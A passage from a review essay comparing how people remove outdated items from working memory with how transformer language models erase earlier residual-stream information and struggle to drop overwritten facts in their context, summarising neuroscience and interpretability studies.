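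In the first experiment, which used fMRI, the uncued item became as hard to detect as a category that had not appeared on that trial. If the second cue selected it, its pattern returned. In the second experiment, Rose and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and applied a single magnetic pulse to the brain two to three seconds after the first cue. The pulse contained no information about either item, yet classifiers could briefly detect the uncued item again. The effect was larger when the pulse hit a region that specialised in that kind of item, but it also occurred when the pulse hit a different region.

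The third experiment added a pulse after the second cue, when people knew they would never need the uncued item again. This pulse did not bring the item back. The data were about three times more likely if the pulse had no effect than if it had one. For the pulse after the first cue, the data were nearly ten times more likely if it had an effect. The uncued item was hidden but recoverable while people might still need it, and seemed to be gone once they knew they wouldn't.

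These classifiers recognised only categories, so the pulse might have revived the general idea of a face rather than the memorised face. To check, the fourth experiment sometimes showed the uncued item itself in the test, where the correct answer was "no". People wrongly accepted it more often after a pulse, but only in the first test. The pulse apparently revived enough of the particular item to affect their decisions.

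Another problem was that the second pulse always came later in the trial than the first, after people had completed a test, so the item might simply have faded. Fulvio and Postle (2020), in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*, tested this by adding a task with only one cue and one test. The uncued item was irrelevant from the first cue onwards, and the pulse came as early as the first pulse in the original task. A pulse again led the twelve participants to wrongly accept the uncued item more often when they might still need it. When they would not need it, the data were about eight times more likely if the pulse produced no such increase than if it did.

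The data from after the second cue were equally likely whether or not the pulse increased false acceptances, so they neither confirmed nor contradicted the earlier finding. The comparison with the single-cue task is better evidence that removal depends on what people expect to need, although the sample was small and the experiment measured behaviour rather than brain activity.

### Silent storage, episodic memory or weak activity

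Rose and colleagues think that the uncued item was stored in temporary changes to the connections between neurons. This kind of storage is called "activity-silent" because neurons don't have to keep firing to preserve the memory. On this view, a burst of activity that passes through the altered connections takes on their pattern, which would explain why a pulse without content can reveal what someone has memorised.

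A flash of light can serve the same purpose as a magnetic pulse. In *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography*, Wolff, Ding and colleagues (2015) showed people a bright, irrelevant image, which researchers call a ping, while they were remembering a striped pattern. They compare the method to echolocation. The image is always the same, so differences in the brain's response must come from differences in the brain's state.

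*Is activity silent working memory simply episodic memory?* (2021) offers a simpler explanation of the evidence. Like activity-silent working memory, episodic memory (long-term memory for particular events) relies on rapid changes in connections between neurons and needs no continuous activity. People could let an item leave working memory and later retrieve it as something they saw a few seconds ago. Episodic traces differ mainly in lasting well beyond the few seconds that activity-silent traces are supposed to survive. They should therefore outlast an item's usefulness, so the theory needs a further reason why the magnetic pulse revived only items that people might still need. Perhaps people were preparing to retrieve only those items.

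A third explanation is that the neurons never fell silent and the classifiers missed weak activity. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) argue for this in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, after reanalysing EEG data from one of the experiments with pings. They corrected part of the analysis in 2022 because their baseline method had distorted one comparison. In the corrected figure, sessions with strong decoding early in the delay contain a sustained signal for unattended items that people might still need, but not for discarded items. If they are right, much of the evidence for silent storage comes from recordings that were too noisy to show weak activity, but setting an item aside still differs from discarding it.

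Recordings from inside the brain are less noisy than scalp recordings. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (2021) reports that neurons representing a remembered item fell silent and later became active again, often after other neurons had fired. The silence is hard to attribute to a weak signal. But electrodes sample only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons, and others may have represented the item while these were silent.

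The effect of the ping itself also has two possible explanations. It could disturb a network that stores the item silently, or it could make existing activity stand out more clearly from the noise (Karabay, Wolff and colleagues, 2025, *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*). *Neural mechanisms of learned suppression* (2025) found signs of both. When people had only a location to remember, ordinary EEG tracked it continuously. In a later session that included another task, the location signal fell to baseline, but a ping could still reveal the location.

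In *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory*, Stokes, Muhle-Karbe and Myers (2020) recommend distinguishing whether an item is currently guiding behaviour from whether neurons are firing to maintain it. An item that a person has set aside for later might be stored with or without this firing.

### How a removed item affects the next judgement

A removed item can also bias how people see or remember the next one. Someone who remembers a line tilted at 120 degrees on one trial and a line at 90 degrees on the next is more likely to report the second line as 92 degrees than as 88. This pull towards an earlier item is called serial dependence, and it suggests that people don't fully remove an item when a trial ends. Fulvio and Postle cite a study in which a magnetic pulse to the prefrontal cortex between trials strengthened the pull, as if it had revived the old item.

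*The Influence of Active Removal from Working Memory on Serial Dependence* (Shan and Postle, 2022) used this bias to compare two ways of discarding an item. Participants memorised two striped patterns, A and B, in different places. A cue then showed that they could discard one, say B, and a third pattern, C, appeared. In the overlap condition, C always appeared where B had been, so the two patterns competed for the same location and people had good reason to remove B actively. In the no-overlap condition, C appeared somewhere new and people could simply stop attending to B. On the next trial, participants reported the tilt of a single pattern.

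In a preliminary study with 96 people, reports on the next trial were drawn towards B in the no-overlap condition, as usual, but shifted away from B in the overlap condition, where Shan and Postle had expected no bias. Sensory adaptation could explain a shift in the opposite direction, whereas cutting a binding or letting an item fade would not produce one. After someone looks at a tilted line for a while, neurons tuned to that tilt respond less, and a vertical line seems to lean the other way. Shan and Postle propose that people can deliberately trigger a similar change to suppress an item they no longer need, which they call hijacked adaptation. They also point to an fMRI study by Lorenc and colleagues in which the brain pattern for a discarded item seemed to turn into its opposite.

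Attempts to replicate the bias gave less clear results. A preregistered online experiment by Shan and Postle with 208 people found no reliable effect of B in either condition. It also failed a basic check, because in the overlap condition even the item that people had kept did not attract their next report. A laboratory experiment with 25 people found a shift away from B of about 1.3 degrees in the overlap condition, compared with 2.5 degrees on the same measure in the preliminary study. But the no-overlap condition showed a weaker shift in the same direction, and the two conditions did not differ reliably. The evidence that active removal reverses the bias is therefore weak.

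In a later experiment, reported in *EEG Correlates of Active Removal from Working Memory*, Shan and Postle (2025) looked for effects of B within the same trial. They again tested 25 people and used a mathematical model to estimate how strongly each pattern influenced reports of C. In the no-overlap condition, B had a strength of 0.25, about a tenth of C's. In the overlap condition, its strength was −0.10, which was reliably lower than in the other condition but not reliably different from zero. Active removal of B thus left no detectable trace of it in people's answers. Unbinding would predict this result, and so would hijacked adaptation if the suppression were slight. The result also conflicts with the 2022 laboratory experiment, in which reports of C in the overlap condition were drawn towards B.

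The EEG results have similar limits. Waves of activity travelling from the front of the brain to the back, which researchers associate with deliberate control, were stronger in the overlap condition. However, the difference began about 700 milliseconds before the cue, when people did not yet know which pattern to discard, so part of it must reflect general preparation. A ping later in the trial produced a smaller response in the overlap condition, as we would expect if neurons tuned to B had become less sensitive. But every participant completed the no-overlap blocks first, and the response changed over the first few blocks in a way that suggests practice. A second measure showed no sign of a practice effect, but on that measure the difference between conditions narrowly missed statistical significance.

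*Active Removal of Information from Working Memory*, a doctoral dissertation (Shan, 2025), adds an fMRI experiment with the same task. Active removal suppressed the location of the discarded pattern, and a ping was then less likely to bring that location back. Only withdrawing attention did not suppress it. Location was the context people used to identify which pattern to report, so the brain may remove an outdated item partly by suppressing the context used to retrieve it. Shan concludes that this erases the item's trace in the connections between neurons, although a ping might also fail to revive a trace that has only become very weak.

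## How do transformers erase what their own earlier layers wrote?

Researchers can record every number in a transformer's residual stream and work out which component contributed what. No brain recording comes close to this, so erasure in a model is easier to observe than removal in a person. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave an early reason to look for erasure. The stream's vectors have a fixed number of entries, or dimensions, and a single MLP usually has four times as many neurons. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to one, and so do the neurons in later layers. Information stays in the stream unless a layer removes it, so space should be scarce.

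Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components relieve this pressure by erasing what earlier layers wrote, which they called "memory management". Some MLP neurons had output weights that pointed almost opposite to their input weights. Some attention heads attended mainly from each position to itself and had weights that tended to reverse what they read. They described this slight evidence as hints, and noted that such components might delete information only under certain conditions. Their paper mostly analysed models with at most two attention layers and no MLPs.

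### One head's output, cancelled by six others

Suppose u is a direction in the residual stream, represented by a vector of length one. An early head writes 3u. A later head reads the stream and writes −2.7u. The stream now contains

3u − 2.7u = 0.3u

so a tenth of the original remains. To measure this in a real model, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, used a projection ratio:

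PR(a, b) = (a·b) / ‖b‖²

This ratio is the proportion of vector b present in vector a. In the example, b is 3u. If nothing else lies along u, the ratio for the stream is 1 after the early head writes and 0.1 after the later head writes. The ratio for the later head's output is −0.9.

Janiak and colleagues applied this measure to GELU-4L, a four-layer model trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. They ran 300 samples of the training data through the model and tracked how much of each component's output survived. One first-layer head, L0H2, stood out because its output stayed in the stream almost intact through the second layer, then nearly vanished during the third layer's attention step, where the ratio fell to 0.12. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote output that opposed L0H2's, and together they typically removed 90.7% of it. In the middle half of cases, the share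 removed ranged from 70% to 113%, so the six heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

Two components can write in opposite directions for unrelated reasons, so Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to L0H2. They subtracted L0H2's output from the input that these heads use to compute their values, and left everything else alone. The heads then mostly stopped cancelling, and the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. This is good evidence of erasure, but only for one head in one very small model. L0H2's function is unclear, though it seems to involve a token's position in the text. The experiment also did not show that later layers use the space that the six heads clear, which is the benefit memory management is supposed to bring.

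### How erasure misleads researchers

Erasure makes direct logit attribution, a common method for finding out what a component does, less reliable. The last residual vector is a sum of component outputs, so a researcher can multiply each output separately by the model's final matrix to get that component's contribution to each token's score, or logit. This method assumes that later layers haven't erased what the component wrote.

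Suppose each unit of u adds one point to the score for the word "bottom". Direct logit attribution assigns 3 points to the early head and −2.7 to the later head. A researcher who looks only at the early head will conclude that it strongly promotes "bottom", although the two heads together add only 0.3 points.

Janiak and colleagues deliberately produced this mistake in GELU-4L. Given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicted "bottom", with "top" in second place. According to direct logit attribution, L0H2 favoured "bottom". When the researchers replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text 300 times, its attribution score hardly changed, so the head could not have been working out the answer from the prompt. The same replacement greatly changed the scores of four other heads. In a separate test on ordinary text, the six erasing heads cancelled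 an average of about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

Researchers can instead disable a component and see how the output changes, but erasure complicates this too. If the later head writes −2.7u only because it detects 3u, disabling the early head removes both. The score falls by 0.3, which is the correct net effect but doesn't show that the early head had written ten times as much. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this kind of compensation in several families of models, up to Llama-7B. They count it as erasure only if the later component responds to the earlier one, not if a third component drives both in opposite directions.

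In these models, a few neurons often did much of the compensating. When Rushing and Nanda disabled one late head in Llama-7B, the most active compensating neuron, out of 11,008 in the final MLP, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens tested. These results show no fixed set of erasing components comparable to the six heads in GELU-4L. Part of the compensation came from rescaling rather than erasure. Disabling a head usually shortens the residual vector, so the rescaling step before the final matrix magnifies everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this can offset around 30% of a head's direct effect.

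### Neurons that write against what they detect

Elhage and colleagues' remark about neurons with opposed weights went largely unexplored until Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined every MLP neuron in 12 models. In most recent models, a neuron's output is

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

where x is the rescaled residual vector and the three w's are learned weight vectors. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The neuron therefore checks the stream for two directions, w_gate and w_in, and adds some amount of a third, w_out.

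Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by the cosine similarity between these vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a depletion neuron, w_out points roughly opposite to w_in and lies along the same line as w_gate. When the neuron detects the direction for "review", it writes the negative of that direction. A conditional depletion neuron has a gate that detects something unrelated, such as that the next word is a verb, and removes "review" only when that condition holds. Enrichment neurons add more of what they detect.

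All 12 models, which had between half a billion and nine billion parameters, showed the same broad pattern. Enrichment neurons dominate the early and middle layers, while the much rarer depletion neurons appear mostly in the last few. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they detect, and over 80% of those are conditional enrichment neurons. Gerstner and Schütze point out that an earlier study of GPT-2, an older model with ungated neurons, found the equivalent of depletion neurons mainly in the early layers. Where depletion happens may therefore depend on the design of the MLP.

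The purpose of depletion neurons is less clear. Gerstner and Schütze examined neuron 31.9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, whose weights relate to the word "again". It often activates strongly on punctuation when the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", so it may stop the model from choosing "again" in their place. Other strong activations add some of the "again" direction back in contexts that have no obvious connection with the word. Gerstner and Schütze speculate that the stream sometimes drifts towards "minus again" by accident, because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and that the neuron corrects this. Where "again" is a plausible next word, the neuron slightly strengthens it, which is the opposite of depletion. They generally found depletion neurons harder to interpret than enrichment neurons, even though they had chosen examples they expected to be easy. They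 also inferred what neurons do from weights and activations without disabling any, so the idea that depletion neurons remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word remains a hypothesis.

Measurements of whole layers seem to put erasure in a different place. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared each layer's output with the residual stream it is added to, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. A negative cosine similarity means the output partly opposes what is already in the stream. Some early layers mostly strengthened the stream, but the rest of the first half tended to oppose it. Around the middle, the sign abruptly flipped, and later layers strengthened the stream. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same change in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters,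 including versions trained to reason at length. In 35 of 36 combinations of model and test, the change came between 56% and 75% of the way through the network. Harder problems did not consistently move it.

One method finds depletion in late layers and the other finds erasure in early layers. Both can be right because they measure different things. Weights show what a neuron would do if it were active, but not how often or how strongly it is active. Gerstner and Schütze also did not classify attention heads. The cosine similarity covers both attention and MLPs as the model runs, but it compares a layer's output with the whole stream and doesn't identify the information that the layer cancels. Csordás and colleagues add that a layer can write new features while it erases old ones, and the measure will miss the new ones. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, is the largest model in any of these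 studies, and the evidence from it is the least specific. Researchers have traced erasure from one identified component to another only in much smaller models.

### Words whose parts become unreadable

Information that probes can no longer recover is another kind of evidence for erasure. Models split uncommon words into tokens that may mean nothing by themselves. Llama-2-7b, for example, divides "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". To use the word, the model has to assemble its meaning at the last token, because earlier positions have no access to later ones.

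Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe used the residual vector at one position to predict the token there, one of the three tokens before it, or the next one. At most positions, probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after the early layers. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy dropped sharply within those layers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

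Feucht and colleagues turned the drop into a score and used it to search text for sequences that each model treats as units. For Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered from Wikipedia were multi-token words or names, but for Llama-3-8b only 5% were. The method also missed almost all of the words and names in the text. Some of the other sequences, such as "gold medalists", looked like sensible units, and no definitive list exists to check them against. Still, these results make the score a poor guide to which words a model has assembled. They tested only Llama models of this size, and only names that the models knew.

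Token erasure may not be erasure in the strict sense either. The probes show that information has become hard to read, but Feucht and colleagues did not identify a component that writes its negative. The information can't have disappeared altogether, because different input texts always give a transformer language model different internal representations, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They also found no two texts that shared a representation in billions of comparisons on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations.

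The proof implies that information about the "astern" in "northeastern" survives at its own position in every layer, even where a linear probe can't find it. If two texts differ only in their last token, their representations are the same at every earlier position and can differ only at the last one. If the residual vectors there were identical at any layer, all later layers would also produce identical outputs, which the proof rules out. By the standard of absence set out earlier, the token is therefore never absent, though it may still be very hard to recover in practice. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies GPT-2, separates the guarantee that only one text fits the final-layer vectors from the difficulty of computing that text efficiently.

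Information about the preceding tokens more obviously survives elsewhere, at their own positions. Feucht and colleagues found no such drop at the earlier positions in a name. "Star" remains readable at its own position after it has become unreadable at "Wars".

### Information that stays because nothing removes it

In a toy experiment from 2026, small transformers kept information in the residual stream long after it stopped being useful for prediction, although we might expect a model to clear such information out if space in the stream is scarce. The training sequences came from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unobserved states. The information was the outcome of a coin toss, which affected each sequence for a while and then stopped mattering. Removing the outcome from the stream long after that point made no difference to the model's predictions, but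 removing it while it still mattered made them much worse, which shows that the removal technique worked.

Narrowing the stream did not solve this by itself, probably because attention could work out the result again from tokens still in the context. The models dropped old outcomes only when the stream was narrow and several expired coins had to share it, and then they dropped the oldest first. This fits Elhage and colleagues' idea that models delete information because they run short of space, and it suggests that irrelevance alone isn't enough. People, by contrast, stop being slowed by an irrelevant list within a second or two of learning that they won't need it. We can't tell from the experiment whether a component cancelled the old outcomes or attention stopped retrieving them, and a toy model with a few coins is weak evidence about a large model, which has far more space and far more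 to store.

Accurate erasure is also difficult because each layer receives a rescaled copy of the stream, without direct information about its original scale. Suppose other components double the length of the residual vector before the later head acts. The head's input along u is then halved, and if its output shrinks in proportion, it writes −1.35u instead of −2.7u and leaves 1.65u behind. To cancel accurately, a component must be tuned in advance to the vector's length.

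A model can make old information relatively smaller more easily than it can cancel it. In GPT-2 XL, the residual vector grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. After rescaling, what an early layer wrote has about a fifth of its original weight, even though no component has changed it. Csordás and colleagues also found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. A direction can therefore fade without being erased, and a later layer could still read it if its weights were sensitive enough.

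Erasing everything that later layers have already read would also harm some models. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports a test on two-layer transformers trained to sort numbers, in which the first MLP's output was deleted from the final vector after the second layer had used it. This caused failures in at least five of the models, because that output held information that the second layer had not fully passed on.

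### What later tokens can still read

Erasure comes too late to change the keys and values that a model has already cached. Suppose that the early head is in layer 5 and the erasing head is in layer 20. From layer 6 to layer 20, the stream at a given position contains 3u plus everything else, which we can call r. Leaving rescaling aside, each attention head in those layers computes

key = W_K(r + 3u) = W_K r + 3W_K u

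value = W_V(r + 3u) = W_V r + 3W_V u

where W_K and W_V are that head's key and value matrices. Only from layer 21 do the keys and values contain 0.3u instead of 3u.

Suppose a later token attends to this position with weight 0.4 at layer 12. It receives 0.4 × 3W_V u, or 1.2W_V u. The same weight at layer 25 would bring in a tenth as much of u. The erasing head in layer 20 also runs at the later token's position, so it might cancel the copy there. But the layer 12 head transforms what it copies, and the result may point in a direction that the erasing head does not detect.

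This argument follows from the architecture and doesn't show how often old information takes this route. For the route to matter, some head in layers 6 to 20 must have matrices that respond to u, and later tokens must attend to that position. Janiak and colleagues tracked L0H2's output within the residual stream at each position, but not through the keys and values that other positions read.

A much larger effect of the same kind occurs in recent models. At a few tokens, usually including the first, some entries of the residual vector become hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these "massive activations" in seven Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers writes them, and the MLP in the 31st writes values of similar size and opposite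 sign, which brings the vector back to normal. In the layers between, the affected positions produce nearly identical keys whatever the token, and many heads give those keys a large share of their attention, so values that the model eventually cancels influence where later tokens attend throughout most of the network.

But these values contain almost no information about the text, since over 98% of the vocabulary triggers them in first position. The pull on attention doesn't depend on them either. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra rescaling step, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how many heads concentrate attention this way fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. The case confirms that late cancellation leaves earlier keys unchanged, but it doesn't show that outdated facts reach later tokens this way.

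*Which the Eye Fears* (2026) asks why the middle layers leave massive activations alone, when any of them could in principle subtract the excess. It answers that these layers barely read the affected entries, because the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the input matrices of the MLPs, largely block them. This is hard to reconcile fully with Sun and colleagues' account, in which the same entries shape the keys. If this explanation is right, a model can also keep old information from affecting later layers without erasing it. A 3u that no later matrix responds to would stay in the stream at full strength but would not reach the cache in any usable form.

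Two proposed architectural changes would have opposite effects on the example. *Deep Delta Learning* (2026) has each layer read the existing content along a chosen direction, compare it with a target and write a correction. If the direction were u, the target zero and the correction full-strength, none of the 3u would remain in the stream. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) builds on a design that gives later layers separate access to the raw output of every earlier attention step and MLP, instead of a single running sum. In such a model, a later layer could still read the 3u at its own position after another component had written −2.7u.

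## When a fact is updated in the context, does the model let go of the old one?

When a user corrects a fact, the old version stays in the text and its keys and values stay in the cache, so the model has to pick out the current version each time the fact matters. Researchers test this ability by giving a variable a series of values and asking the model for the latest one.

### Accuracy falls as old values pile up

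Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and, some lines later, "visual art: Basquiat". Each category received 3 to 400 values, shuffled among updates to the other categories. The model then had to state the last value of every category. The models, tested until May 2025, ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4.

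Each doubling of the number of values lowered a model's accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. With 400 values per category, the largest models still did fairly well, but nearly all the medium-sized ones had dropped from perfect scores to zero. When interference was low, wrong answers were usually values from just before the last one, but as interference increased, the errors came from much further back. Models that reasoned before answering mostly did no better, and telling models to forget the earlier values barely helped.

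More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the amount of text the same and changed only the number of categories to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when it had to report two categories but less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46, a drop that length alone can't explain. A model that fails this test might therefore still answer correctly if asked about one category at a time.

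Wang and Sun contrast the models' steady decline with human performance, which levels off after a certain number of updates. They suggest that people unbind old values and models do not. But they did not test people, and they take the human plateau from a 2009 study by Oberauer and Vockenberg. Nobody can hold 46 current values in working memory, so the two curves come from very different tasks. The contrast is a reason to investigate whether models lack a removal process, but it isn't evidence that they do.

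The interference may be worse in quantized models, which store weights less precisely to save memory. *Compress and Forget* (2026) reports this effect in a version of the task with 1 to 96 values.

### Old values disrupt new ones more than the reverse

New information can also disrupt memory for older information, which psychologists call retroactive interference. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) compared interference in both directions by giving models identical sequences and asking for either the first or the last value of a category. They tested 39 models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-5, including o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

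On average, the models gave the first value correctly 96% of the time with 50 values per category and 25% of the time with 300. Their accuracy on the last value fell from 94% with three values to 3% with 300. Every model did worse overall on the last value than on the first. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, where learning a new association disrupts the old one more than the old one disrupts the new.

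When models got the last value wrong, 56% of their answers were other values from the same category, and most of the rest contained no value. Only 0.2% were values that did not appear in the sequence.

The size of the imbalance varied widely between models. Chattaraj and Raj summarise accuracy across all levels in a score with a maximum of about 188. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 on first values and 170 on last values, GPT-5 scored 186 and 99, and o1 scored 186 and 22. The last-value score for o1 looks suspicious because a model would get exactly 22.0 if it were always right with three values and always wrong with ten or more, and o4-mini has the same score. Such an abrupt drop could reflect a problem with the form of the answers. Llama-3.2-3B's results are also odd, with 0% accuracy on first values at the easiest level and 76% at the hardest. The asymmetry is too consistent to depend on a few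 such cases, but the scores of individual models may be unreliable.

The two studies also disagree about whether larger models resist old values better. Wang and Sun found that they do. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in how well models remembered first values, but only 6% for last values, which is not reliably different from zero. They suspect that this is partly because their sample contained more mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token.

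Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early values have an advantage because every later token can attend to them. They did not examine attention, and the evidence for a general bias towards the earliest value is mixed. In their experiment, wrong answers at the easiest level were mostly values from the start of the sequence. But in a simpler task with two old values, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B gave the more recent one in all 54 errors where it answered with an old value.

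### An old value wins while the current one is readable

In that simpler task, Guo and colleagues gave a single variable several values and added unrelated lines to control the prompt's length. In 20-line prompts, Qwen2.5-7B was right 91% of the time with two old values and 51% with eight. In 80-line prompts, these figures fell to 70% and 38%. The model was almost always right on prompts of the same length without overwriting. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the variable and two were other values from the prompt.

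Multiple-choice questions can hide a model's tendency to answer with outdated information. On ICF-Bench, another group's test of forgetting within a context, Qwen2.5-7B was about 70% accurate on both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. But old preferences made up 82% of its errors on open-ended questions and 29% on multiple-choice questions.

Guo and colleagues used 1,200 dialogues in which users change their preferences about food, music and learning to study what happens inside the model. When Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old value, their probes could still read the current one. The record of the current value was slightly weaker in these cases, as the probes gave it a probability about 7 points lower than on correct answers, after adjustment for prompt length.

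Guo and colleagues then measured how much attention went to old values from the position where the answer appears:

old-value share = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

where A_old and A_current are the total attention weights on the old and current values. In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points and could be zero. An update also shifted attention towards old values in five models, compared with prompts of equal length that contained no conflict, but this happened even when the models answered correctly.

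Llama's attention may be harder to summarise. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) measured attention to the item a model needs to retrieve in the N-back task. The measure peaked at 39% and 72% in two Qwen models but stayed below 10% in two Llama models, for reasons the paper could not explain.

A difference in attention could be a side effect of the error, so Guo and colleagues changed individual components. They took 120 prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B failed and made a successful twin of each by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments. The old values stayed in the same places but now belonged to other variables. They then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured the recovery:

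R = 100 × (g_replaced − g_failed) / (g_successful − g_failed)

where g is the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one. A recovery of 100 closes the gap completely. Copying the residual stream in late layers gave a recovery of 78, and copying it in early or middle layers gave about zero. Copying the keys of the old assignments gave 49. Copying the key of the current assignment gave −21, which made the error worse, so that key was not what had gone wrong.

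Swapping the old keys is the closest thing in these studies to unbinding. The copied keys come from lines in which the old value belongs to a different variable, so the swap weakens the link between the old value and the variable in the question. The value vectors, which carry the content, stay the same. The swap recovers about half of the gap, which suggests that much of the problem comes from bindings that the model never removed.

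Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, was small enough to search every attention head. Removing the heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of errors on new examples, compared with 9% for random heads from the same layers. Of the attention one important head gave to the current and old values, 75% went to the current value on correct trials and 40% on trials where the model answered with an old value. On these errors, the head attended mostly to the old values, while what it would copy from the current value hardly changed.

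An update can also succeed at first and fail later. In 82 of 121 failures, Pythia-160M favoured the current value right after the update and switched to the old one only as the conversation went on. When Guo and colleagues repaired the update's key, they corrected 93% of errors if the question came immediately, but 9% if the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first.

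Mentioning an old value again can lead a model to answer with it, even when the mention clearly says the value is out of date. In 600 pairs of dialogues, the user remarked that the old value was an earlier choice and no longer current. Qwen2.5-7B answered with the old value 15% of the time when this remark came long before the question, and 37% of the time when it came shortly before. GPT-4o never did in either condition.

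Finally, while the models were running, Guo and colleagues raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones in selected heads. When they adjusted the change to each prompt, accuracy rose from 16% to 95% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 42% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B, and three other models improved by similar amounts. Almost all answers that had been right stayed right. A cruder method with a fixed change corrected only 13 of 491 old-value errors in Qwen2.5-14B.

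This method needs a program that can already identify the current value, so it is mainly useful as a causal test. It shows that attention can control the answer even in Llama, where the attention measurements did not separate right answers from wrong ones. In the Qwen and Mistral models, restating the current value before the question worked better than redirecting attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, restating it raised accuracy only to 65%, so the model often gave a wrong answer just after being given the right one.

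### How many weak competitors can outweigh one strong one

Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a one-layer model that copies whichever value it attends to. If the attention scores of the current and old values are s_c and s_o, softmax gives

P(current) / P(old) = e^(s_c − s_o)

Now suppose there are k old values, each with a score Δ below that of the current value. Among the values of this variable, the chance of choosing the current one is

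P(current) = 1 / (1 + k·e^(−Δ))

If Δ is 3, the model retrieves the current value 95% of the time when there is one old value, 50% when there are 20 and 5% when there are 400. The current value and its score don't change, but the old values, though individually weak, together take most of the attention. To stay as accurate, a model would have to widen the gap in scores as old values accumulate.

This formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of k. The curve is nearly straight in the middle, much like the decline that Wang and Sun measured. The formula doesn't explain why, in their tests, Llama 4 Maverick did far worse when it had to report 46 categories instead of two, although the text contained the same number of old values for each category. It has no term for how many questions the model must answer.

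A model won't necessarily favour the latest value just because it is nearest to the question. Many models represent position by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on where each token is, which makes the attention score a sum of cosine waves in the distance between them. Because cosines rise and fall, the score can increase with distance. With a single wave that repeats every ten tokens, the score is 0.81 at a distance of 1 and −1 at a distance of 5, so a current value at 1 gets about six times as much attention as an old value at 5. Adding five more tokens before the question changes the distances to 6 and 10, and the scores to −0.81 and 1. The old value now gets about six times as much attention as the current one, although the order of the two values hasn't changed.

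Real attention heads combine many waves, and a model with several layers can learn other ways to track order. The argument shows only that this way of encoding position does not guarantee a preference for recent values, so a model has to learn that preference.

### Finding the right letter and misjudging it

Gong reached a different conclusion with the N-back task, in which a model reports whether the current letter matches the one N places earlier. Gong tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. At N = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of letters that matched one a place away from the correct position, but for only 4% of other non-matching letters.

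Gong and Zhang had earlier proposed, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, that self-attention itself causes the limit because it can't focus precisely enough on one position and spills onto its neighbours. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, proposed that models mix several items in their internal representations, so they have to suppress the irrelevant ones to recall the right one. Gong set out to test these explanations against each other.

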